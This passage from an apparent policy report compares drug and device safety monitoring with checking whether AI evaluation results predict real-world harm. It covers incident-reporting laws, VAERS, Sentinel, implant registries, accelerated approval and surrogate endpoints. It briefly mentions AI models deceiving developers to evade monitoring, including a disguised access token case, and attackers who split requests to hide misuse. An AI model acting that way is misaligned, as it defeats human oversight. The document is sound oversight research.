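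The hacking example falls under security, and the self-harm example mostly under human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean researchers have neglected the topic. The counts can't show which problems matter most, because they depend on who attended the workshop and which papers the staff found.

Several of the barriers would affect a paired record. The correct answer often arrives late, is expensive to establish, or never becomes known. A doctor who uses a chatbot's diagnosis may not learn for months whether it was right. People's questions can also drift away from those in the test, so a failed forecast may reflect a change in use instead of a bad test. Companies have little incentive to share what they find, and much of it is proprietary or covered by promises to customers. Participants also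 asked whether baselines had been established before monitoring began, and wanted thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger action. A forecast sheet supplies a baseline, and its interval can serve as the threshold.

Rao and colleagues mostly document problems, and they report repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. Their open questions include which measurements can carry over from testing to real use. Evaluators can answer this question for a particular test by choosing an outcome that the developer can count after release.

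### Which incident reports the law requires

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended systems for reporting harms after release, reasoning that even perfectly designed safety rules can't prevent every bad outcome. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, mentions their report in its findings and includes a reporting duty, but that duty is much narrower than tracking outcomes would require.

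According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

1. Someone gains access to the model's weights, steals them or changes them without authorization, and this results in death or injury.
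2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. In the hacking example, the developer might not have to report any of the 36 confirmed misuse cases. OpenAI's case of the disguised access token is closer to the fourth kind, but deciding whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk takes judgment, and the developer decides first.

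New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same four kinds of event. Once the act takes effect, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that it has occurred. Large developers that fail to report can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the New York State Senate's text.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report them to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no jurisdiction beyond these three that requires reports specifically on AI incidents.

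Outsiders will see little of what developers file, because both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. Each state will instead give its legislature and governor a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

Even with full access, an analyst would struggle to use the reports. Both states' laws require a form with the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not the model's version, the state of its safeguards or how much people were using it. The laws appear to let either state add those three entries.

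## How drug and device regulators track products after approval

Companies usually test a new drug on a few thousand patients before a regulator approves it. That is too few to reveal a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, so regulators keep collecting evidence while millions of people use the product. They take reports of suspected harm, search health records, follow patients who have implants, and require researchers to register trials and publish the results. Regulators and researchers have had decades to learn where each method fails, and their experience is useful to anyone who wants to collect outcome data for AI models.

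### Reports of suspected harm

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with drugs and devices from companies, hospitals, doctors and patients. Drug companies have 15 days to report a serious side effect that the label doesn't mention. Device makers and hospitals must also report some problems, while doctors and patients can mostly choose whether to report. The British equivalent, the Yellow Card scheme, began in 1964 after thalidomide, a drug that many women took during pregnancy, caused severe birth defects.

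The FDA's main drug database, FAERS, held about 24 million reports going back to 1969, according to an agency slide presentation. Vaccines and devices had separate databases, VAERS and MAUDE. In all, the FDA says, seven databases received about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. On March 11, 2026, the agency launched a single system to replace them, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that companies' reporting duties stay the same.

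Such reports helped reveal a rare side effect of the COVID-19 vaccines that the trials had little chance of detecting. After the FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, some young men developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, within days of a dose. Analysts later found about 71 cases per million second doses in boys aged 12 to 15. At that rate, a trial that vaccinated 1,000 boys would have had a 7% chance of including even one case.

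VAERS, which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), accepts any report of a medical problem after a vaccination, however implausible the connection. By June 11, 2021, it had received 1,226 reports of myocarditis after about 296 million doses. *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes how CDC doctors checked 484 reports about people under 30 against a written definition. A probable case required new symptoms such as chest pain, an abnormal heart test, and no other identifiable cause. A confirmed case also required evidence from heart tissue or a scan. At the time of writing, 323 of the 484 had met the definition.

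The CDC also knew how many doses people had received, so it could calculate rates. Including unconfirmed reports, there were 40.6 myocarditis cases per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29, and 4.2 in females the same age. On June 23, the CDC's advisory committee weighed this harm against the benefit, estimating that a million second doses in those males would prevent 560 hospitalizations over 120 days and cause 39 to 47 myocarditis cases. The committee kept recommending the vaccines for everyone aged 12 and over, and the FDA added a warning to the fact sheets.

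Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022), in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, continued the count to the end of August 2021. By then VAERS had received 1,991 reports, of which 1,626 met the definition. They used insurance claims from 2017 to 2019 to estimate how many cases would have occurred without vaccination. Among males aged 16 and 17, they expected 1.3 cases per million in any seven days and found 105.9 per million in the seven days after a second Pfizer dose, about 79 times as many. The average over all 354 million doses was 4.6 per million, so an analyst who didn't separate people by age, sex and dose would have seen a much smaller problem.

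The committee's estimate can also be checked against the later count, but only because the committee wrote down a number. For boys aged 12 to 17, it had expected 56 to 69 cases per million second doses. Oster and colleagues found 71 among those aged 12 to 15 and 106 among those aged 16 and 17, even though they counted only cases that met the definition. The committee's range was too narrow because it allowed for an error of only 10% either way. A better range would probably not have changed the decision, since the committee expected the vaccine to prevent 215 hospitalizations per million in that age group.

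Analysts can rarely calculate how often a drug's side effects occur from reports submitted after approval. The FDA warns that data from FAERS, its database of adverse event reports, cannot be used for this. Reports don't require proof that the drug caused the event, many events go unreported, some are reported twice, and publicity can increase reporting. FAERS also lacks a count of the people who took each drug. Making reporting mandatory doesn't solve the problem, since Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions.

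Without a denominator, analysts often compare drugs by the share of their reports that mention a particular problem. The usual statistic is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = (share of this drug's reports that mention the problem) / (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose 50 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention liver injury, compared with 1,000 of the 100,000 reports on other drugs. The shares are 5% and 1%, so the ratio is 5, which is a good reason to investigate. It doesn't mean the drug is five times as likely to injure the liver. If a news story about liver injury prompted 25 of the 50 reports, the ratio without those 25 would be about 2.6.

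### Searching health records

The FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. Over the next year, it received a large number of reports of serious bleeding in people taking dabigatran. Warfarin also causes bleeding, but doctors had known this for half a century and seldom reported it, so the FDA could not tell from the reports which drug had the higher risk of bleeding.

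The FDA answers such questions with Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems. A 2007 law required the FDA to build a system that could draw on records of 100 million people by 2012. Each member keeps its own records and arranges a copy in a common format. The FDA writes one analysis program and sends it to all the members, who run it on their own computers and return summary counts. An archive of AI evaluations could use the same method to answer questions about secret transcripts. Because an insurer knows who filled a prescription and for how many days, the counts come with a denominator.

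The FDA used the pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran and warfarin. It found 1.6 hospitalizations for bleeding in the stomach or gut per 100,000 days on dabigatran, against 3.5 on warfarin. For bleeding in the skull, the rates were 0.8 and 2.4. Dabigatran looked safer than warfarin in these records, although the reports had made it look dangerous.

Part of this second answer was also wrong. The comparison did not fully adjust for differences between patients, and doctors may give a new drug to younger or healthier people. In 2014, the FDA announced results from a larger study of about 134,000 Medicare patients, which matched users of the two drugs on age, illnesses and other characteristics. Bleeding in the skull was still much rarer with dabigatran, but major bleeding in the stomach or gut was 28% more common.

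The main weakness of health records is that they provide a denominator for calculating rates but don't show whether the product caused the difference between two rates. One solution is to compare people who have all used the product. For the COVID-19 vaccines, Gargano and colleagues cite the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a system based on electronic health records, which showed a higher risk of myocarditis in the week after a dose than 22 to 42 days after the second dose. Everyone in that comparison had chosen to get vaccinated, so differences between people who do and don't get vaccinated can't explain the result. However, even in a system built for this purpose, the numbers were too small to give a rate for every age group.

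### Following every implant

England and Wales have recorded hip and knee replacements in the National Joint Registry since 2003. After each operation, the hospital reports who the patient and surgeon were and what the labels on the parts said. If the patient later has a "revision", an operation to replace or remove a part, the hospital reports that as well. The registry can then calculate what share of each design has failed after one year, five years or ten.

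In the 2000s, many surgeons fitted hips in which both the ball and the socket were metal, hoping they would last longer in active patients. One was the ASR, made by Johnson & Johnson's company DePuy. The FDA cleared a version of it without a clinical trial because it resembled products already on the market. The metal surfaces shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. By 2010, the registry showed that about 12–13% of ASR patients needed a revision within five years. DePuy recalled the product that August, after selling about 93,000 worldwide.

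The registry also let researchers check whether the problem was limited to one company. In 2012, Alison Smith and colleagues at the University of Bristol analyzed about 400,000 hip replacements from the registry, including about 31,000 metal-on-metal hips with a stem in the thigh bone. They estimated that 6.1% of 60-year-old women who had a metal-on-metal hip with a 46-millimeter ball would need a revision within five years, compared with 1.6% of those who had a 28-millimeter metal ball in a plastic socket. Metal-on-metal hips with larger balls also failed more often than those with smaller ones, which the researchers could find only because the registry recorded ball size.

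Registries are slow. DePuy had sold the first version of the ASR hip since 2003, but measuring its five-year failure rate required following patients for five years. Revision is also an imperfect measure of failure. The registry counts a patient who is in pain but too frail for another operation as a success. After a public warning, surgeons examine patients more closely and may operate earlier. Hospitals fail to report some revisions.

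### Registering trials and reporting results

Drug companies used to be able to run several trials and publish only the ones that went well. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. The 2007 law that led to Sentinel also requires researchers to register most trials of approved drugs and devices on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, and generally to post the results within a year of collecting the main data. It allows fines of thousands of dollars a day.

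Compliance with the rules on reporting trial results has been poor. An early study of about 13,000 trials found that 13% had posted results within a year. The government clarified the rules in 2017, and in 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at the University of Oxford checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under them. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The government had not fined anyone. Companies complied more often than universities, and sponsors that ran many trials complied more often than those that ran few.

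Studies that carry no legal duty may be a closer match for AI evaluation. Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's risk of a disease or outcome, so checking one resembles checking whether a test score predicts what happens later. In *Planned but ever published?*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2024) looked up 928 observational studies (in which researchers don't assign treatments) that were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov and planned to develop or check such models. They estimated that only about 3% of the studies had led to a publication two years after they began, and about 27% after ten years.

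Some of these studies were still recruiting patients, and the search could have missed a few publications, so the figures don't show that researchers hid the rest. But 76% of the studies planned to develop a new model, and only 7.4% planned to share data on individual patients. Researchers in this field, like those who build AI benchmarks, seem to prefer making something new to checking what already exists. Researchers registered 7.9% of the studies only after completing them, which defeats much of the purpose of registration. An AI evaluation register should therefore record both the run date and the filing date.

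### What makes the records linkable

Each of these methods depends on linking an early event, such as an injection or an operation, to a later outcome. The records need to identify the product and, usually, the person, and analysts have to agree on what counts as the outcome.

| Method | Product | Person | Outcome | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAERS reports | Brand and dose number | Age and sex, with follow-up through doctors | Standard medical terms, then a case definition | Doses given, counted separately |
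| Sentinel | Code on the pharmacy bill | Insurer's member number | Diagnosis and treatment codes | Days on the drug |
| Joint registry | Catalog and batch numbers from the labels | National health number | Revision surgery | All recorded first operations |
| Trial register | Registration number of the trial | Not needed | Main outcome, named in advance | All registered trials |

The standard terms come from a shared dictionary called MedDRA. If one doctor writes "heart attack" and another writes "myocardial infarction", both reports end up under the same term. According to the FDA, FAERS also follows an international format for reports. For vaccines, trained coders choose the terms.

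Device makers in the US also have to label most products with a unique device identifier, under a 2013 FDA rule. The code has a fixed part that identifies the manufacturer and model, and a variable part that gives details such as the batch, serial number or date of manufacture. An investigator can therefore investigate a whole design or a single bad batch.

Identifying the person matters because patients move. If a surgeon in Leeds fits a hip and a surgeon in London replaces it, the registry needs the patient's national health number to link the two operations. Tracking is harder in Sentinel, which usually cannot follow patients who change insurers.

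### What carries over to AI

Trial registration is the easiest of these practices to copy because it concerns what researchers do and needs no data about the public. The problem has been enforcement, but a few large developers and government institutes run most tests of the leading AI models, so a register of those tests would have far fewer late reports to chase than ClinicalTrials.gov. An institute could also require an entry number before testing a model, as medical journals made registration a condition of publication. If the developer printed that number in the model's safety documentation, anyone could identify tests whose results went unpublished. White and colleagues used trial numbers this way to match registrations with publications.

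People who write about AI policy have favored reporting systems over other parts of the medical model. Bommasani and colleagues recommend mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. They would start with a narrow list of harms, because systems with broad criteria have sometimes collected too much noise. VAERS suggests that a short list can work alongside broad intake. It accepts reports about any problem, but the CDC and FDA had named myocarditis in advance as one of the conditions to watch for. An AI reporting system could likewise accept any report and give priority to the outcomes on evaluators' forecast sheets.

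One of their suggestions is to exempt developers from mandatory reporting if they do enough testing before release and publish a summary. This would reward testing, but it would harm validation by removing outcome data for the very models that have test results to compare with it. A different reward, such as a longer deadline for less serious reports, would be better.

AI reporting would also need a background rate, like the 1.3 cases of myocarditis per million that Oster and colleagues expected without a vaccine, which they could take from records made before the vaccines existed. Some AI outcomes, such as harmful chatbot replies, need no background rate because they can't happen without AI. But for a forecast about break-ins at hospitals, analysts need to know how many happened before attackers had the model, and victims report only some of them. Institutes should collect such figures now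 for the harms they expect to forecast, since most people already use AI models and periods unaffected by them will become harder to find.

Sentinel's method could work with developers' logs. Each developer could count, for instance, its active accounts and those with confirmed hacking misuse, without any conversation leaving the company. The developers would first have to agree on common definitions and a common log format, which took the health insurers a lot of work. They would also have to keep the logs long enough. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Google's cloud platform for AI models keeps logs of prompts and answers for 60 days for certain powerful models. The forecast sheet for the ten-day test covers 90 days, plus 30 for open cases, so an account's first conversations could be deleted before an investigator reads them.

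### A product that changes every week

A hip implant stays the same for as long as it is in the body, but a developer may change a model's weights, instructions, tools or filters in any week. Suppose the developer in the example makes one change a week for 90 days, creating about 13 versions, and investigators confirm 36 misuse cases in total, or about three per version. The true average for a version with three cases could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9, so nobody could tell a safer version from a more dangerous one.

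The developer could keep some users on the tested version, but this works only for common outcomes. If 5% of users stayed on it, they would account for 3 million of the 60 million account-months. At 0.6 cases per million, investigators would expect about two cases.

A code like the device identifier is more practical. The fixed part would name the model's weights, and the changing part would list the instructions, tools and safeguards. Analysts could combine versions with the same weights and filter, and check whether the rate shifted when the developer changed something else. The evaluators should decide in advance which changes end the count, as the forecast sheet does for safeguards. Otherwise they might be tempted to choose the grouping that makes the forecast look best.

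The code would also have to name the company that runs the model. Ansari points out that when Google's platform runs Anthropic's models, it applies its own filter for images of child sexual abuse as well as Anthropic's. A request can therefore be refused on one platform and accepted on another, even if the weights are the same.

### One patient against billions of chats

A hip replacement patient has at most two hips and a national health number, whereas a chatbot user may have several accounts or share one with family, and may have thousands of conversations, most with no visible consequence. Counting conversations can therefore badly overstate the evidence. If 900 harmful replies come from three people who spent weeks provoking them, there are only three independent cases. Analysts should report the number of both conversations and accounts, and calculate uncertainty from the number of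 accounts.

Linking accounts to people would make the data more informative, but a registry that combined chats with hospital or police records would hold extremely private information. Patients who agree to be in a joint replacement registry share the details of an operation, which is much less intrusive. For most purposes, evaluators should look for outcomes they can measure without knowing who the user is.

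The best outcomes would resemble revision surgery, which is hard to miss and which somebody records for their own reasons. For AI-written code, one candidate is a revert, when programmers undo a change. The software that tracks code already stores the original change, the date, and the change that undid it. A company could label each change with the model that wrote it, then calculate the share of each model's changes that are reverted within 30 days. As with revision surgery, this measure would miss some failures, since bad code that nobody notices would count as a success. But the company could check a forecast about coding ability against this rate without anyone reading a conversation.

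### People who hide the harm

Unlike a drug's side effects, misuse of an AI model can be deliberately hidden. Someone using a model for hacking may open new accounts, split the work so that each request looks harmless, or switch to another model. A fall in confirmed misuse could therefore mean that the safeguards work, that attackers have learned to hide, or that they have switched to other models.

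In August 2010, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin replaced it with a version that was harder to crush and inject. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but the economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found that heroin deaths then rose faster in the states where people had misused OxyContin more. Anyone tracking only OxyContin would have concluded that the change was a success. Researchers could detect the rise in heroin deaths because coroners record overdose deaths whatever drug caused them, even if the users had hidden their drug use.

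For AI misuse, the closest equivalents of coroners are the police, insurers and security companies that deal with victims. They see break-ins regardless of which model the attacker used, if any. They usually can't tell which model it was, so their data can't be used to check a forecast about one model. But unlike developers' logs, their data can show whether attacks rose overall when misuse of one model fell.

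### Who holds the records

Drug companies don't control most of the evidence about their drugs after approval. The FDA holds the adverse event reports, and insurers, hospitals and registries hold the health records. DePuy, which makes joint implants, could dispute the joint registry's numbers but couldn't delete them.

The developer of an AI model usually holds most of the evidence about it, and has more reason to protect the model than an insurer has to protect a particular drug. A regulator that sent out a Sentinel-style program would have to trust the developer to run it on complete data. Auditors could check the developer's work by adding a few invented misuse cases to a copy of the logs and seeing whether the program finds them. They could also compare the developer's user count with its billing records.

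Ansari argues that a regulator should run the reporting system itself, as in medicine, because the company that deploys a model may have something to hide. This helps with harms that users or victims can see, but less with misuse that only the developer can detect.

Nobody has all the logs for models with published weights, and Ansari writes that these models are approaching the abilities of the best closed ones. Companies that host these models for customers could still count users and misuse cases, which would cover part of the models' use.

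### Does the medical model fit?

Weidinger and colleagues recommend that AI evaluators learn from drug safety because side effects often result from complicated interactions that occur only in use, particularly when doctors prescribe a drug for an unapproved purpose or to patients whom the trials left out. In another of their examples, reports in MAUDE showed that some medical devices failed for patients of particular races, and this informed guidance on who should take part in trials of such devices.

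Bommasani and colleagues stress that a reporting system lets a regulator learn about harms it hadn't thought of, without first restricting what companies may do. They also expect it to cost little compared with other regulation, because companies write reports only when something goes wrong. That is probably true for companies, but somebody has to read the reports. They mention an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency's mandatory reporting scheme will cost it billions of dollars over ten years, a cost they think the benefits will justify.

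Ansari calls drug monitoring the right model for tracking what deployed AI systems can do, because it examines the product as people use it and is designed to pick out a few severe cases from many minor ones. But he says none of the three fields he compares with AI matches it exactly, and he considers anti-money-laundering rules the closest in structure. Banks check who their customers are, watch huge numbers of small transactions and report suspicious ones, and the customers may be trying to deceive them. These rules seem a better guide to the misuse of AI for hacking, while drug monitoring suits harms to ordinary users, such as bad medical advice. He takes from aviation the idea of separating accident reports from legal blame, so that pilots and airlines have less reason to hide mistakes.

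Weidinger and colleagues list several ways in which generative AI differs from earlier products, such as giving different answers to the same question. This is a weak reason to reject the medical model, because the same pill also affects two patients differently, and regulators deal with that by counting outcomes. A more serious difference is that developers deliberately leave the product's purpose open. A regulator approves a drug for a particular condition and dose, which largely determines what counts as success and whom to compare. A chatbot has no approved use, so somebody has to define a use before measuring anything. The forecast sheet does this for one outcome at a time, which is workable but will leave most uses unmeasured.

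Evidence can also take years to arrive. The warning about myocarditis came about six months after the first vaccinations, the first answer on dabigatran took about two years, and the recall of ASR hips came seven years after the first ones were implanted. Developers often replace a model within a year. Reports and log searches might reveal a problem while the tested model is still in use, but slower evidence will mostly arrive after the model has been replaced, when it can only help to judge the test.

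Regulators can make companies cooperate in ways that AI institutes mostly can't. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, so it can approve one on early evidence and require the company to collect more.

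## Approving drugs on early evidence with a duty to confirm it

In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA began approving some drugs before anyone knew whether they helped patients live longer or feel better. This practice, which the FDA calls accelerated approval, is the closest precedent for releasing an AI model after a short test and collecting the proof later.

A company can ask the FDA for accelerated approval if its drug treats a serious disease and patients lack good alternatives. The company can show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for a benefit patients would notice, instead of showing the benefit itself. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is usually the share of patients whose tumors shrink. The FDA has to judge that the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict the benefit.

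In return, the company must run a confirmatory study to check the benefit. Before approval, it commits to dates for submitting the study's protocol, completing the study and reporting the results, according to FDLI's *The Accelerated Approval Program*. If the study succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval but doesn't have to.

### How many approvals held up

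By the end of 2021, the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals and converted half of them to full approval, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022). Beakes-Read and her colleagues work for the drug company Amgen and defend the program. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed cancer drugs for longer and counted each approved use of a drug separately. Another study covers only cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, all at least five years old. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) summarized it, and RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, gave the breakdown.

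| Source | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beakes-Read and colleagues | 278, all diseases, 1992–2021 | 50%, after a median of 3.2 years | 12% | 38% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, cancer, 1992–2022 | 61%, after a median of 3.1 years | 18%, after a median of 3.8 years | 20% |
| RAPS | 46, cancer, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |

Conversion does not always mean that a drug has shown a clinical benefit. In the study of 46 approvals, the FDA had converted 63%, but only 43% of the drugs had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. Among the 102 converted cancer approvals that Tibau and colleagues examined, 34 confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer. One reason is that the confirmatory trial often measures a surrogate too. According to *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, every confirmatory trial measured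 a surrogate for 23 of 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017. Evaluators would make the same mistake if they tried to confirm the results of a hacking test by running another hacking test.

Many confirmatory trials also finish late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) looked at 100 trials that companies had completed, or should have completed, by September 2021, and found that 54 were late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) counted 104 approvals with unfinished trials, including four with trials between five and almost twelve years behind their original dates. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

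Beakes-Read and colleagues give a more favorable account, in which 22 of the 30 approvals that had been waiting longest were on schedule. But the FDA had revised the schedule for 12 of those 22, in some cases for good reasons, such as the pandemic or cancers that progressed more slowly than expected. Beakes-Read and colleagues also report that the median time to withdrawal fell from 10.4 years for approvals in the first decade to 3.5 years for approvals since 2012. Part of that fall is an artifact, because approvals since 2012 could have taken at most ten years to withdraw by the end of 2021.

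Of the factors a regulator can control, the best predictor of a quick answer is whether the confirmatory study is already running at approval. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years when it was and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Companies may start early on the drugs they trust most, which would explain some of the gap. But an early start also saves time, and once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

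### Makena, 2011 to 2023

The FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early, mainly on the basis of one trial. *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women* reports that 36.3% of the women who got the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those who got a placebo. The researchers had stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear. Premature babies are more likely to die or fall ill, so the FDA judged that fewer early births would probably mean healthier babies, though the trial was not designed to test this.

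The FDA approved Makena on February 3, 2011, and required a larger trial. The results were due in 2016, and the FDA later allowed two more years, according to RAPS. In March 2019, AMAG, which then owned the drug, announced that the trial had failed. The trial had enrolled nearly four times as many women as the first, and the drug neither reduced early births nor improved the babies' health.

Outside advisers then voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal, and the FDA's drug center proposed it in October 2020. Covis Pharma, which bought AMAG, contested the proposal. The FDA granted a hearing in August 2021 and held it in October 2022.

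Covis Pharma (2022) argued that the second trial had mostly enrolled women outside the US who were at much lower risk, and so had too few early births to detect a benefit. It offered new analyses of a high-risk subgroup and asked to keep selling the drug while it ran another trial. Witten (2023), who presided over the hearing, reports the replies in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*. FDA staff had looked for groups of women in whom the drug worked better, and found none that explained the difference between the trials. They objected that Covis had devised its analyses after seeing the data, and when they applied one of these to the first trial, the pattern did not appear. A statistician on the committee added that low numbers might have been a good excuse if the second trial had leaned toward a benefit, but it hadn't.

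The committee voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not verified the benefit to babies, and 14 to 1 against keeping Makena on sale during another study. One member pointed out that most drugs in trials are not on sale. The patient representative said that if Makena were on the market, she would find a way to get it instead of joining a trial. The FDA withdrew Makena and its generic versions on April 6, 2023. According to Fortune (2023), the agency had never before formally forced a drug with this kind of approval off the market, because companies had always agreed to withdraw their drugs first.

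Makena was therefore on sale for twelve years, the last four of them after its confirmatory trial had failed. The drug's effect on early birth disappeared in that larger trial. Nobody could then test whether reducing early births would have helped the babies, so the case doesn't show that early birth is a bad surrogate for babies' health. An AI forecast can fail for the same reason, because the score would not repeat if the test were rerun. Evaluators should rerun the test before they conclude that the score is unrelated to the outcome.

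### What the 2022 reform changed

Until 2022, the FDA could urge but not require companies to start the confirmatory study before approval. An FDA official quoted by RAPS said of drugs that met every other criterion, "we couldn't say no". Withdrawing an approval was so slow that the agency usually tried to persuade companies privately to withdraw drugs voluntarily, according to AgencyIQ's *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement*.

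A reform that Congress passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory study be under way before approval or within a set time afterward. It also makes companies report progress every six months and shortens the withdrawal procedure. It didn't apply to withdrawals already in progress, such as Makena's. The FDA can also choose whether to require an early start. MPR News' *FDA has new leverage over companies looking for a quicker drug approval* (2023) points out that the law's wording is only "may require."

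The early results look good but are weak evidence that the reform made a difference. According to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect*, 10 of 11 new products with accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory studies running or finished. But in the study by Tibau and colleagues, 79% of the cancer approvals converted to regular approval had met the same standard before the reform, and 11 products are too few to distinguish 10 out of 11 from 79%.

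### Testing a surrogate across many trials

Approving a drug on a surrogate endpoint is a bet that an effect on the surrogate will bring an effect on the outcome patients care about. Researchers check the bet by collecting trials that measured both. Each trial contributes one point: the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true endpoint, each compared with the control group. Then they fit a line:

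effect on true endpoint = a + b × (effect on surrogate) + error

The trial-level R² measures how closely the points follow the line:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true effects from their average)

An R² of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the true effect exactly, and an R² of 0 means that it doesn't help at all. Here are five hypothetical cancer trials:

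| Trial | Extra patients whose tumors shrank (percentage points) | Extra months of life | Months predicted by the line | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 40 | 3 | 3.6 | −0.6 |

The best-fitting line is 0.4 + 0.08 × (extra tumor shrinkage). The squared errors add up to 3.6 and the squared distances from the average of 2 months add up to 10, so R² is 1 − 3.6/10 = 0.64. In a real analysis, researchers would also give large trials more weight, because small ones measure both effects poorly.

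This surrogate would pass the R² cut-off of 0.6 that some researchers use, but that shouldn't reassure anyone, because five unrelated points would produce a fit this good about one time in ten. If a new drug shrank tumors in an extra 25% of patients, the line would predict 2.4 extra months of life, with a 95% prediction interval from about −1.5 to 6.3 months. That interval is more useful to a regulator than R² because it includes the possibility that the drug shortens lives. The cut-offs are also arbitrary, and *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* makes this point about the ones Germany's health technology agency uses.

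Researchers also conclude too easily that a surrogate is valid. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reviews studies of whether the time before a cancer grows can stand in for survival. In 47 of them, researchers concluded that it could. Only 24 of those reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no numerical argument for the conclusion.

### Why one trial is not enough

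Within a single trial, patients whose tumors shrink often live longer than those whose tumors don't, but this may be because healthier patients do better on both measures. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a drug that shrinks more tumors will save more lives.

Suppose that tumors shrink in 20% of patients in the control group. Those patients live 20 months on average and the other 80% live 10, so the group's average is 12 months. The drug shrinks tumors in another 20% of patients, but they still live only 10 months. In the drug group, patients whose tumors shrank live 15 months on average and the rest live 10, so shrinkage and survival are still clearly related. Yet the group's average is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 months, the same as without the drug.

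A drug can also shrink tumors but cause harm in other ways. The FDA approved olaparib for some ovarian cancers in 2014 because it shrank tumors in a trial with no control group. In the confirmatory trial, according to *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*, it had a negative effect on survival compared with chemotherapy, and its manufacturer later withdrew it for that use.

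The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a valid surrogate should capture the treatment's whole effect on the true endpoint. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that this was hard to establish from one trial, because a single trial usually has too few patients and the analysis relies on an assumption that the trial's data can't be used to test. Statisticians therefore began pooling trials.

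### Evaluation scores as surrogates

For AI, the evaluation score is the surrogate, a release is the trial, and the change in the outcome rate is the true endpoint. In the running example, each point would show how many more tasks a new model solved than the developer's previous model, and how much the rate of confirmed misuse changed after its release. The institute would need to link its tests so that the scores are on one scale.

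The mistake in the cancer example is also possible here. In one model's logs, the accounts that get the best attack code may also do the most damage, but perhaps only because skilled attackers write better requests and would do more damage with any model. This correlation therefore doesn't show that a model with a higher score will cause more misuse.

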